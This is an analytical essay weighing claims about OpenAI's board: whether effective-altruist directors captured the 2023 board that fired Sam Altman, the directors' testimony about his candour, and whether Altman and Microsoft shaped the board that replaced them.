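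Karnofsky had been off the board for two years when it fired Altman. To connect Toner to Anthropic this way, an accuser has to go from her former employer, Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, who ran it, and then to his wife and her brother. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about these links at his deposition in Musk v. Altman on October 1, 2025. Sutskever confirmed the family relationships but had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's past at Open Philanthropy. Loeber called the connection "a hint of corporate conflict", which seems about right. Karnofsky had a serious conflict of interest, but Toner didn't acquire it by having worked with him.

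The 2017 disclosure named another housemate and adviser, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. His old ties to Karnofsky were at least as close as Toner's, yet a board that critics associate with Altman's allies elected him. Such ties evidently don't show which side a director will take in a dispute over management.

### How many directors belonged to the group

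The size of the alleged bloc depends on who counts as a member. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* linked only Toner and McCauley to effective altruism. Semafor added Adam D'Angelo, counting three directors with "deep ties", and described Sutskever's views on AI as generally sympathetic to the movement. The Daily Beast said all four directors who remained after the firing had tacit or explicit links to it.

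Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* examines Semafor's claim linking D'Angelo to effective altruism. Semafor noted that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, and sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. It also said he had repeated concerns about AI that are common among effective altruists, but gave no examples. Obsolete asked several long-time effective altruists, and none of them considered D'Angelo one. His name had never appeared on the movement's main online forum, while Toner's had appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24.

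A count of forum mentions measures social prominence better than belief, so D'Angelo may still worry about AI. Forum commenters who had looked at his few public remarks disagreed about whether he does. But there is little sign of loyalty to the movement. His most obvious outside interest was Poe, his own company's AI chat product, which partly competed with OpenAI. He also kept his seat in the deal that brought Altman back, which would be odd if Altman's supporters had seen him as part of the faction they wanted to remove.

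The table below gives three counts of the group. The narrow count includes directors who had held a post at Open Philanthropy or an EA charity (Karnofsky, McCauley and Toner). The middle count adds D'Angelo. The wide count also includes Musk, Sutskever and Shivon Zilis. Outside commentators have described all three as worried about an AI catastrophe, though they described Zilis that way mostly because of her connection to Musk.

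| Date | Directors | Narrow count | With D'Angelo | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| End of 2020 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| End of 2021 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| End of January 2023 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| November 16, 2023 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The narrow group never came near a majority. It held three of the ten seats for a few weeks in autumn 2021 if Karnofsky and Toner overlapped on the board. If D'Angelo is also counted, it held half the seats in November 2023, enough to block a decision but not to make one.

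Only the wide group had a majority, and it had one for most of three years. If it had been a faction, it could have dismissed Altman at any point during that time. Sutskever evidently did not see it as one. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that this had not been feasible until several directors left, and that he had been waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

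Another problem with the wide count is that it includes Altman himself, who, as Obsolete points out, signed a public letter about the risk from AI in May 2023. If worrying about catastrophe makes a director part of the bloc, his firing was a dispute among its members.

### The remark about destroying the company

In the days after the firing, the directors met OpenAI's executives, who told them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled Toner replying with something to the effect that it would be consistent, and thought she had put it "even more directly than that". His own answer at the time was "definitely 'No'", although he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

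The accusers read the director's remark as an admission that she would sacrifice the company to an ideology. An ordinary company director who talked like this would be in trouble, but OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission, and the company's survival was a means to that. If destroying the company could never be consistent with the mission, the nonprofit's control over the business would have had little point. Sutskever accepted in his answer that it could be consistent, but not that it was that week.

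Much therefore depends on whether Toner was stating the principle or recommending the outcome. She told The Wall Street Journal that December that the directors had wanted "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", according to Fortune (2023). In that statement she explained the firing without denying the remark. Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, offers better evidence in her favour. When nearly all the employees threatened to leave, the board gave way and reinstated Altman, which suggests that it did want the company to survive. But it may also have given way because the staff would otherwise have rebuilt OpenAI inside Microsoft, which would have served nobody's mission.

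### The call with Anthropic

The merger talks are more damaging, because they involved a competitor with family ties to a former director. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said the board then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic on the Saturday or Sunday after the Friday firing. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the discussions ended very quickly.

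After the deposition came out, Toner disputed parts of this in a public post, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. Her own deposition, played at the trial in May 2026, also covered the talks. Field and Lopatto (2026), who followed the trial for The Verge, report that the board had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI.

| Point | Sutskever, under oath | Toner |
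|---|---|---|
| Who arranged the contact | Didn't know whether Toner approached Anthropic or Anthropic approached her | Publicly: she was not the one who made the call happen |
| What the other directors thought | "A lot more supportive" than he was, and none of them unsupportive | Publicly: disagrees that anyone other than Sutskever supported a merger |
| Toner's own position | The most supportive, as he recalled it | Under oath: "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" |

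Toner's wording, as quoted, implies that Sutskever had supported a merger. He denied this under oath, saying he had been "very unhappy" about the idea. She may have meant only that the others did not support it either. Marketing AI Institute also says that Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but in the transcript he said he didn't know who had approached whom.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A director who thinks a merger is worth considering may well seem supportive to a colleague who hates the idea, and Sutskever could not definitely remember anyone advocating it. The accounts do conflict on the other directors' attitude. Sutskever was under oath, while Toner's denial was a social media post, but Sutskever was recalling a brief discussion from almost two years earlier and often said he was unsure.

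The employees' mass threat to leave came on Monday, as TechCentral reported that week, so it can't explain a call held over the weekend, but the executives' warnings might. If the directors already thought that OpenAI was about to lose its management, Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI executives, was an obvious place to look for replacements. But the accusers can fairly object that it was also the least suitable place, given Karnofsky's marriage, and that by Sutskever's account the idea ended because of Anthropic's practical difficulties, without the board refusing it.

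### What would establish capture

These ties are good evidence of affinity. Toner and McCauley came from the same small community, shared a concern about AI risk and probably found it easy to trust each other. To show capture, the accusers would also need evidence of control and of a breach of duty.

The pair held two of the six votes, so they needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo to remove Altman. The charge of capture therefore depends on showing that the two men followed the pair's lead, and the testimony suggests otherwise. Toner said that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She has an interest in saying so, but her account fits Sutskever's testimony that he had been considering the removal for at least a year. He also said that it was most likely D'Angelo who asked him to write up his evidence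 against Altman.

The effective altruists on the board also did not control future appointments. The board was deadlocked over its empty seats for much of 2023, and a faction that could choose new directors would have filled them.

The question of duty is harder to settle, because the movement's aim of preventing an AI catastrophe overlaps so much with OpenAI's mission. Khosla's complaint does raise a possible conflict, since a director who thought only about catastrophe might give too little weight to the free doctors and tutors. But a director could make that mistake honestly. It would be evidence of capture if she ignored the benefits because the movement expected her to, or favoured Anthropic for the sake of her friends there rather than because she thought it would be safer.

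If the two directors exchanged private messages with people at Open Philanthropy or Anthropic before the firing, those messages could show this. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether Anthropic had contacted any director that November, he said he had heard speculation but nothing definitive.

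## The reply that the 2023 directors acted over honesty and oversight

Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the board fired Altman because it did not trust him, not because of a dispute about AI safety, as Fortune reported. She and McCauley have since said much the same under oath. On their account, Altman withheld information, misled them and resisted supervision until they could no longer do their job.

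If they are right, the charge of capture is much weaker. A nonprofit's board exists largely to supervise the chief executive, and directors might dismiss one they could not believe, whatever their views on AI. The accusers would then have to show that the concern about honesty was a pretext, or that the directors would have forgiven the same conduct if they had worried less about AI.

### The directors' account

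Toner gave a detailed public account in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*. Fortune (2024) reported her statement that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. In a passage transcribed in *Helen Toner ex-OpenAI board member*, she also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those worked. In a clip replayed on the Bloomberg podcast *OpenAI Part 5*, she said all four directors who fired Altman had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them.

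Jurors in Musk v. Altman watched her video deposition in May 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she testified the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" and had no single cause in mind. She was not surprised to hear nothing about ChatGPT in advance, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. But Robertson and colleagues report that the lack of notice helped convince her Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

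McCauley's deposition matched this closely. She told the court that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour, and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

Some of the alleged incidents are specific enough to check. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million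 OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

The ChatGPT complaint is more debatable. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected such a success, so Altman's silence may have been a misjudgement rather than a deception. But the complaint did not come only from directors with ties to effective altruism. Zilis, who left the board in March 2023, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about it, and that it was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness and represented her, which is a reason for caution, but she had texted Altman her support just after the firing, so she doesn't seem to have been his enemy then.

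### Sutskever's 52-page memo

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever sent the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining executives and setting them against each other. He testified that he thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

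Either D'Angelo or all three independent directors had asked for the evidence. Sutskever had already told them his opinion of Altman, so the memo supported a case they had heard before. Toner testified that Sutskever's concerns and those of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had materially advanced the board's own, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

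Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him how he had checked several of his claims.

| What Sutskever wrote | Where he got it | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about what the executive Jason Kwon thought of sending a model, GPT-4 Turbo, to an internal safety board | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon |
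| Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, passing on a conversation with the executive Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati criticised him | Apparently Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended some of their meetings |

Sutskever had suggested in the memo that directors might talk to certain colleagues, but he never discussed with the directors whether anyone should, and he said it had not occurred to him to speak to those colleagues himself. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He told the lawyer he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

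This was a poor way to investigate a chief executive, and nobody seems to have asked Altman for his side, but the claims could still be true. Murati later testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*, and this appears to be the episode in the memo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her main worry, that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. She had also given Altman written criticisms of his management in September 2022, long before there was a case against him. Still, her testimony and the earlier claims come from the same witness, although she faced a penalty for lying when she testified.

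Murati now runs a rival company, which might make her harsher about Altman, but in November 2023 she was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. Sutskever founded a rival too, but he confirmed the memo despite having reasons to go easy on Altman. When he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

The weakness of the memo also matters less for the complaints about ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the Startup Fund than for those about Altman's treatment of his executives. The directors knew from their own dealings with Altman what he had told them about the first three, but they had heard about his treatment of executives largely at second hand.

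### The empty seats and the attempt to remove Toner

The remaining directors replaced none of the three colleagues who left in 2023. *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times reconstruction from that December reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes a clash between Altman and other directors over who should fill the three seats. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, summarises earlier Times reporting that the board had been fighting for over a year, partly about replacements. The fight over these seats must have been shorter, since the first became vacant only ten months before the firing.

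The board could deadlock over a new director without anyone acting in bad faith. It now had three founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three independent directors, and electing anyone took four votes if all six took part. One new director could therefore decide every later dispute, including one over whether Altman should keep his job, so both sides had reason to hold out for someone they trusted.

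The dispute became personal in October 2023, when Toner and her co-authors published the paper *Decoding Intentions* at her Georgetown research centre. *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic for delaying a product and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Altman called Toner to say the paper could cause problems. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and he worried about how criticism from one of the company's own directors would look to regulators. Toner called the paper academic and offered to write an apology to the board. Altman then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her but that the two of them disagreed about the damage.

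He had a point, because directors usually raise criticisms of their company inside the boardroom, and it is odd for one to publish a comparison that flatters a direct competitor. Sutskever testified that he found the paper strange and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed Toner's departure with Altman, and "at least at one point" he supported removing her or asking her to leave.

The other directors objected to how Altman sought Toner's resignation. In calls to several of them, he allegedly misrepresented their colleagues' opinions and suggested that others agreed she should resign. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports, citing people familiar with the calls, that he quoted McCauley as saying "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley told her colleagues that this was absolutely false. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed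 significantly from Altman's recollection. However, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views during the talks about his return, according to the same article. The directors hesitated, partly because an apology for one incident could make it look like the only reason for the firing.

If Altman did misquote McCauley's opinion, he had a reason to. He needed four of the six votes to remove Toner against her will. Besides his own vote, he could expect Brockman's and, for a time, perhaps Sutskever's, so he still needed McCauley's or D'Angelo's. Altman may only have wanted to persuade Toner to resign, but she would have found it harder to refuse if she thought she had already lost the vote.

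Toner says the directors were already talking quite seriously about firing Altman when the calls took place, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the talks had begun earlier in the fall. This timing is evidence against the sceptical reading that she fired him to save her own seat. By her account, the calls mattered because they came at a bad moment for Altman and showed the directors the behaviour they were already discussing.

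### Counting the votes

The four directors voted one by one on a 15-minute video call on November 16 and told Altman the next day. Field reports that they also signed a document ending his employment and making Murati interim chief executive. If the written-consent rule from the 2016 bylaws still applied, four signatures were enough to remove Altman from the board without warning him.

The four directors would not have had enough votes a year earlier. The table shows their voting position as the board shrank, and in two situations that might have arisen if Altman had succeeded in removing Toner. It assumes that everyone votes.

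| Board | Directors | Votes needed | Votes against Altman | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until January 2023 | 9 | 5 | 4 | One short |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | 4 | One short |
| After Zilis left in March | 7 | 4 | 4 | Enough |
| After Hurd left in July | 6 | 4 | 4 | Enough |
| Toner removed, seat left empty | 5 | 3 | 3 | Enough |
| Toner removed, an ally of Altman elected | 6 | 4 | 3 | One short |

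On the board of nine, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd could have saved Altman 5–4 by all siding with him, and they plausibly would have. Zilis wished him well after the firing, and Altman publicly thanked Hurd for his help that week. The directors also had a reason to hurry, because they could lose their majority if Altman removed Toner and then filled her seat, as the last row of the table shows.

Sutskever thought about the board in much this way. OpenAI's lawyer read him a sentence from a Wall Street Journal article saying he had waited for board dynamics that would allow Altman to be replaced. Sutskever confirmed it, and spoke of waiting for a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". But he objected to the word "planning", because removing Altman had not seemed feasible for most of that time.

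Critics can fairly call this factional, since Sutskever was waiting for a majority that would suit him. But he was counting how many directors were friends with Altman, and he did not mention anyone's beliefs about AI. The four also waited eight months after Zilis's departure in March gave them enough votes, which a settled bloc would not have needed to do. Sutskever said that in 2023 he had dealt with Toner and McCauley only infrequently before he took his concerns to Toner.

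### Whether shared belief decided the vote

Half the votes against Altman came from Sutskever and D'Angelo, whom most accounts place outside effective altruism. Sutskever was also an unreliable ally of the movement. Within weeks of supporting Toner's removal, he joined her in removing Altman, and days later he opposed the merger with Anthropic that she thought worth considering. In his memo, he faulted Altman for not giving a firm answer when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's future chief executive, was at OpenAI and wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that Altman should have refused outright.

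Sutskever also had grievances unrelated to ideology. In October, Altman had promoted another researcher to the same level as Sutskever, who reportedly took it as a slight. The Times's sources said Sutskever had told directors he might quit, but his lawyer called that "categorically false".

The two men's votes show that the beliefs of effective altruists were not enough to remove Altman, but defenders of the old board often overlook that those beliefs could still have made a difference. The board had six directors, so removing him required all four of the votes against him. If either Toner or McCauley would have voted to keep Altman had she not feared AI, her beliefs decided the outcome.

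#### Those who said it was not about safety

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, became interim chief executive on the Sunday after the firing. He wrote on X that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear had publicly argued for developing AI slowly, so he had no obvious reason to hide a safety motive. But he knew only what the directors chose to tell him, and denying a "specific" disagreement does not rule out a general unease about safety.

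Lightcap, then chief operating officer, had told staff the day before that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial or safety practices, according to Fortune (2023). He wrote this after several conversations with the board, and he did not support the firing.

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the most thorough review. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. They found that the firing came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They also found that the directors' public statement of November 17 had accurately described their reasons. Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the old board acted in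 good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, without warning important people and without letting Altman respond. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That is an easy standard for Altman to meet, since a board may have good reason to dismiss a chief executive it isn't obliged to dismiss.

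Taylor and Summers commissioned the review. Taylor wrote in an update to Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that the two of them had formed the committee to oversee it, interviewed several leading law firms and picked WilmerHale. Neither had taken part in the firing, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. But both had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he was unfit would have been very awkward for them. They published only the summary. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. Zilis testified that the firm's failure to tell the public what really happened concerned her more than anything else about the episode.

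One might expect a committee in that position to go easy on Altman, so its findings that the old board acted in good faith and that the statement was accurate deserve extra weight. Its finding that safety was not the reason for his removal deserves less weight, because it suited both sides. The old directors wanted to rebut the talk of ideology, and the company wanted to reassure customers and investors.

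The finding and Toner's complaint about inaccurate information on safety processes can both be true if the directors objected that they couldn't trust what Altman told them about safety, whether or not any product was dangerous.

#### Altman's doubt

Altman, the main witness against this reply, was asked at trial about the board's explanation that he had not been consistently candid. "I do have doubts that was the full reason," he said, adding that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that he called the firing an "incredible betrayal" for which the board had offered little justification.

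His doubt is reasonable, because the board's public statement was vague and its outside lawyer had advised it to say little. But he is the person the directors accused of lying, and he wasn't in their discussions. His supporting point can also support the directors' account. According to the Times, D'Angelo and McCauley called him that Saturday to ask for help in stabilising the company. As the board considered taking him back, it wanted new directors who could control him. That condition makes more sense if the directors mainly wanted a chief executive they could supervise than if they mainly wanted to slow AI down.

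#### Belief as a reason to take dishonesty more seriously

A middle view is that distrust motivated the firing, while the directors' beliefs about AI affected how much that distrust mattered. McCauley came close to saying this when she testified that doubts were growing about whether the board exercised meaningful oversight just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who thinks of AI as ordinary software might only reprimand a chief executive for misreporting which safety reviews the company has passed, but one who thinks the company may soon build something that could kill a great many people can't treat it as minor.

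This view also explains a text message that fits poorly with the claim that only honesty mattered. On the night of November 19 to 20, Murati told Altman that the directors would not care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". She was paraphrasing hostile talks, late at night, to the man they concerned, so the words may be more hers than the directors'. But in the same exchange she told him the directors had walked her through all their reasons and "the issues with you". If she reported them fairly, they were worried about this particular man controlling artificial general intelligence, which is a judgement about both his character and the technology.

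The choice of Shear supports the same conclusion. The directors appointed a manager known for wanting AI developed slowly and safely, when they could have looked for any competent manager to hold the company together.

The middle view fits the evidence better than either of the simpler ones. The complaints about honesty came from people with different beliefs and interests, and some predate the crisis, so they are unlikely to have been a pretext. But the Times described the three independent directors as united by a concern that AI could become more intelligent than humans, and that concern very likely affected how much risk they would accept from Altman. This is not capture, because the directors' duty to OpenAI's mission includes weighing a chief executive's candour against the danger of the technology.

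### Records that could settle it

WilmerHale's full findings and interview notes would help most. The lawyers interviewed the former directors within months of the firing, before the trial gave anyone a new reason to make their account look better, and could check what each director said against the documents.

The records of the dispute over the three empty seats would be nearly as useful, because they would show whom each side proposed. If the independent directors kept proposing people from Open Philanthropy and its grantees, they would look much more like a faction trying to reproduce itself. Candidates with experience supervising difficult chief executives would support the directors' account. Sutskever's memo about Brockman could show whether he held Brockman and Altman to the same standard of honesty. His lawyers have a copy, and Musk's lawyers complained at the deposition that they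 had never received it.

The four voters' private messages to one another from September to November 2023 would be the most direct evidence of motive. D'Angelo's are especially important because he held no post in the movement and had none of Sutskever's quarrels at work. Messages about false statements and missing information would support the directors. If the four instead discussed slowing OpenAI down, or putting it in the hands of people who shared their views, and only later settled on candour as the explanation, the messages would show that candour was a pretext, as the accusers claim.

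## The charge that management's allies control OpenAI's later board

In September 2020, three years before critics blamed effective altruists for the crisis at OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote that the company was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He was reacting to reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. The next month, Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but as the dominant investor it could block changes to the company's structure.

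The charge has grown since Altman's return in November 2023. Critics now say that he and the investors who wanted him back chose the board that supervises him, and that this board puts their interests ahead of OpenAI's mission.

### Who makes the charge

Musk's lawyers go furthest, alleging that Microsoft "methodically entrenched itself" in OpenAI and helped engineer a 2023 "coup" that seized the board, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Altman's side apparently also called his firing a coup. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

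Former directors have argued that Altman controlled the nonprofit's board in practice and kept it from doing its job. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience that the old ones had.

In June 2025, two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a long collection of complaints. In its summary, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) said that directors with "significant potential conflicts of interest" were overseeing the company's restructuring. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that the media had already reported much of the material, so the Files are more useful as a guide to the evidence than as new evidence. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review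 from autumn 2026, focuses on the current directors' business interests and on how many sit on both the nonprofit and business boards.

Their case runs roughly as follows. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because it could not trust him. Altman no longer had a vote, but Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, so the board could not hold out. Microsoft had projected a $92 billion return on its investment in OpenAI. Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives, who rejected two people with ties to their competitors. The three directors who emerged from the talks added four more, including Altman, and one of the four later took a job under him. The chair runs one of OpenAI's business partners, and Altman owns more than $2 billion of shares in companies that have dealt with OpenAI. During the restructuring, the board agreed to remove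 the limits on Microsoft's returns, and it gave its next two seats to bankers as a stock market listing became a prospect.

### Choosing a board on November 21, 2023

By the Saturday evening after Altman's firing, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ him and his colleagues. The company estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the job offer public on Sunday night. On Monday he signalled that Microsoft would have a bigger role in OpenAI's governance, according to Jones (2023) in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*.

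That Sunday, Fortune reported that the old directors had agreed in principle to step down but had so far refused to do so officially, and that they were vetting their own candidates to replace them. Several people already expected Bret Taylor, the former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, to join the new board.

On Tuesday, November 21, Altman discussed the board by text message with Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined them later. The first public copy of the thread had most of the names blacked out, but a fuller copy came out when Nadella testified in May 2026. The table is based on GeekWire's accounts of both copies.

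| Person discussed | Who raised the name | Microsoft's response | Joined the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Apparently Altman | "Strong strong no" from Scott; Nadella also objected | No |
| Bing Gordon, a longtime Amazon director | Scott | Nadella objected | No |
| Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb | Not clear | Scott called her "great" | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | Favourable | Yes, March 2024 |
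| Ursula Burns, former head of Xerox | Nadella | Favourable | No |
| Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore, both with past roles at Netflix | Smith | Favourable | No |
| Six others, mostly current or former technology executives | Scott | Favourable | No |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Already in the plan | Smith thought him "too risky" | Yes, November 2023 |

Altman first expected a board of five. Nadella asked whether the members would still be Summers, another person and "you three", which suggests that Altman may have hoped for a seat himself. Altman answered that Summers was confirmed and the other places were still open. He later proposed a three-person board of Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing.

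Smith objected to Summers, whom he called smart but "mercurial", and warned Altman that his future "would be decided by Larry". Smith probably expected Summers to break ties between D'Angelo, who had just helped to fire Altman, and Taylor, whom Altman's backers had wanted for days. Altman replied that he would accept it, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He asked whether Microsoft could accept it too, and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

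GeekWire described Microsoft's role as close to a "shadow veto". That seems fair for Greene and Gordon. Altman was asking an investor with no formal say whether a candidate would be "ok", and neither of the people Nadella opposed got a seat. But the old directors might have refused them anyway, and Smith's objection to Summers failed. Of the eleven people Microsoft's executives suggested or praised without objecting, only Desmond-Hellmann ever joined the board. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion.

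The most troubling detail is his reason for rejecting Greene and Gordon, which he told the court was their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. An investor about to share its technology with OpenAI has an understandable reason to worry about such ties, but a charity's board doesn't have the same reason, if it has one at all. Someone who had run Google's cloud business might have been unusually good at judging whether Microsoft's terms were fair to the nonprofit.

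But Altman did not simply get the board he wanted. An article carried by Today in the Markets, citing people with knowledge of the talks, says D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley negotiated together and won an independent investigation and assurances that Altman would not rejoin the board. It also says Altman's backers thought the board needed directors whom investors would take seriously but outsiders would consider independent enough. Either side could reject a candidate, so the directors chosen were people both sides could tolerate.

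### What changes when a chief executive bargains over the board

In November 2023, Altman set conditions for OpenAI's board before he would return as chief executive, although a board normally sets the terms of that job. At trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed him on these conditions, which included removing the old directors and vetting new ones with Nadella's approval. OpenAI's lawyer then had Altman clarify that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

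That is legally correct, since only the sitting members could elect anyone. It doesn't answer the complaint, because the members were voting under the threat that nearly all the staff would leave. In a 2024 podcast clip that Molo played to the jury, Altman conceded that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own.

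One way the bargain could weaken supervision is through the selection of directors. A candidate Altman found unacceptable had little chance of joining the board, even if the old directors admired them. That fits the pattern Shivdasani and Yermack found at companies whose chief executives helped choose directors.

Management could also be safe from its board without having any allies on it. Directors who joined after 2023 know that four directors fired Altman with a valid majority and that three of them lost their seats within a week. Even a director with no affection for Altman might hesitate to try again unless the staff and the investors agreed beforehand.

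The WilmerHale review had a similar problem, because Altman helped to settle who would oversee it.

The nonprofit's lack of staff was another weakness in OpenAI's design, but it isn't evidence that the new directors are more compliant than the earlier ones. Under cross-examination, Nadella said he was not aware that the nonprofit had any full-time employees before March 2026. Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that from 2018 to 2024 the nonprofit had been "an illusion". A board without its own staff has to rely on management to learn what management is doing, and the earlier directors had the same handicap and complained about it.

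### From three directors to eleven

If the majority rule in the 2016 bylaws still applied, any two of the board's three directors, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, could quickly change the board by electing as many new directors as they liked. In March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, the three added Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo and Altman, who then outnumbered them.

Altman rejoined the board less than four months after the reported assurance that he would stay off it. The old directors may have meant the assurance to cover only the initial board, in which case nobody broke it. Either way, they could not enforce it after they left. He got one vote out of seven, but that vote probably matters less than his presence at meetings, since directors who want to discuss his honesty have to arrange to meet without him.

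When Simo joined, she was chief executive and chair of the grocery delivery company Instacart, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). In 2025, after about a year of supervising Altman, she left OpenAI's board to work for him as an executive. Companies do recruit their own directors, who know the business and have had time to impress people. But a director who might want a senior job has a reason to stay on good terms with the person who can offer it. No evidence has come out that Simo voted differently because of this. It would help to know when she and Altman first discussed the job, because any votes she cast after that would deserve more suspicion.

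Adebayo Ogunlesi joined the same year. According to OpenAI, he chairs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, sits on the board of the asset manager BlackRock and was once the lead director of Goldman Sachs. Summers, the member whom Altman's backers had trusted least, left in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

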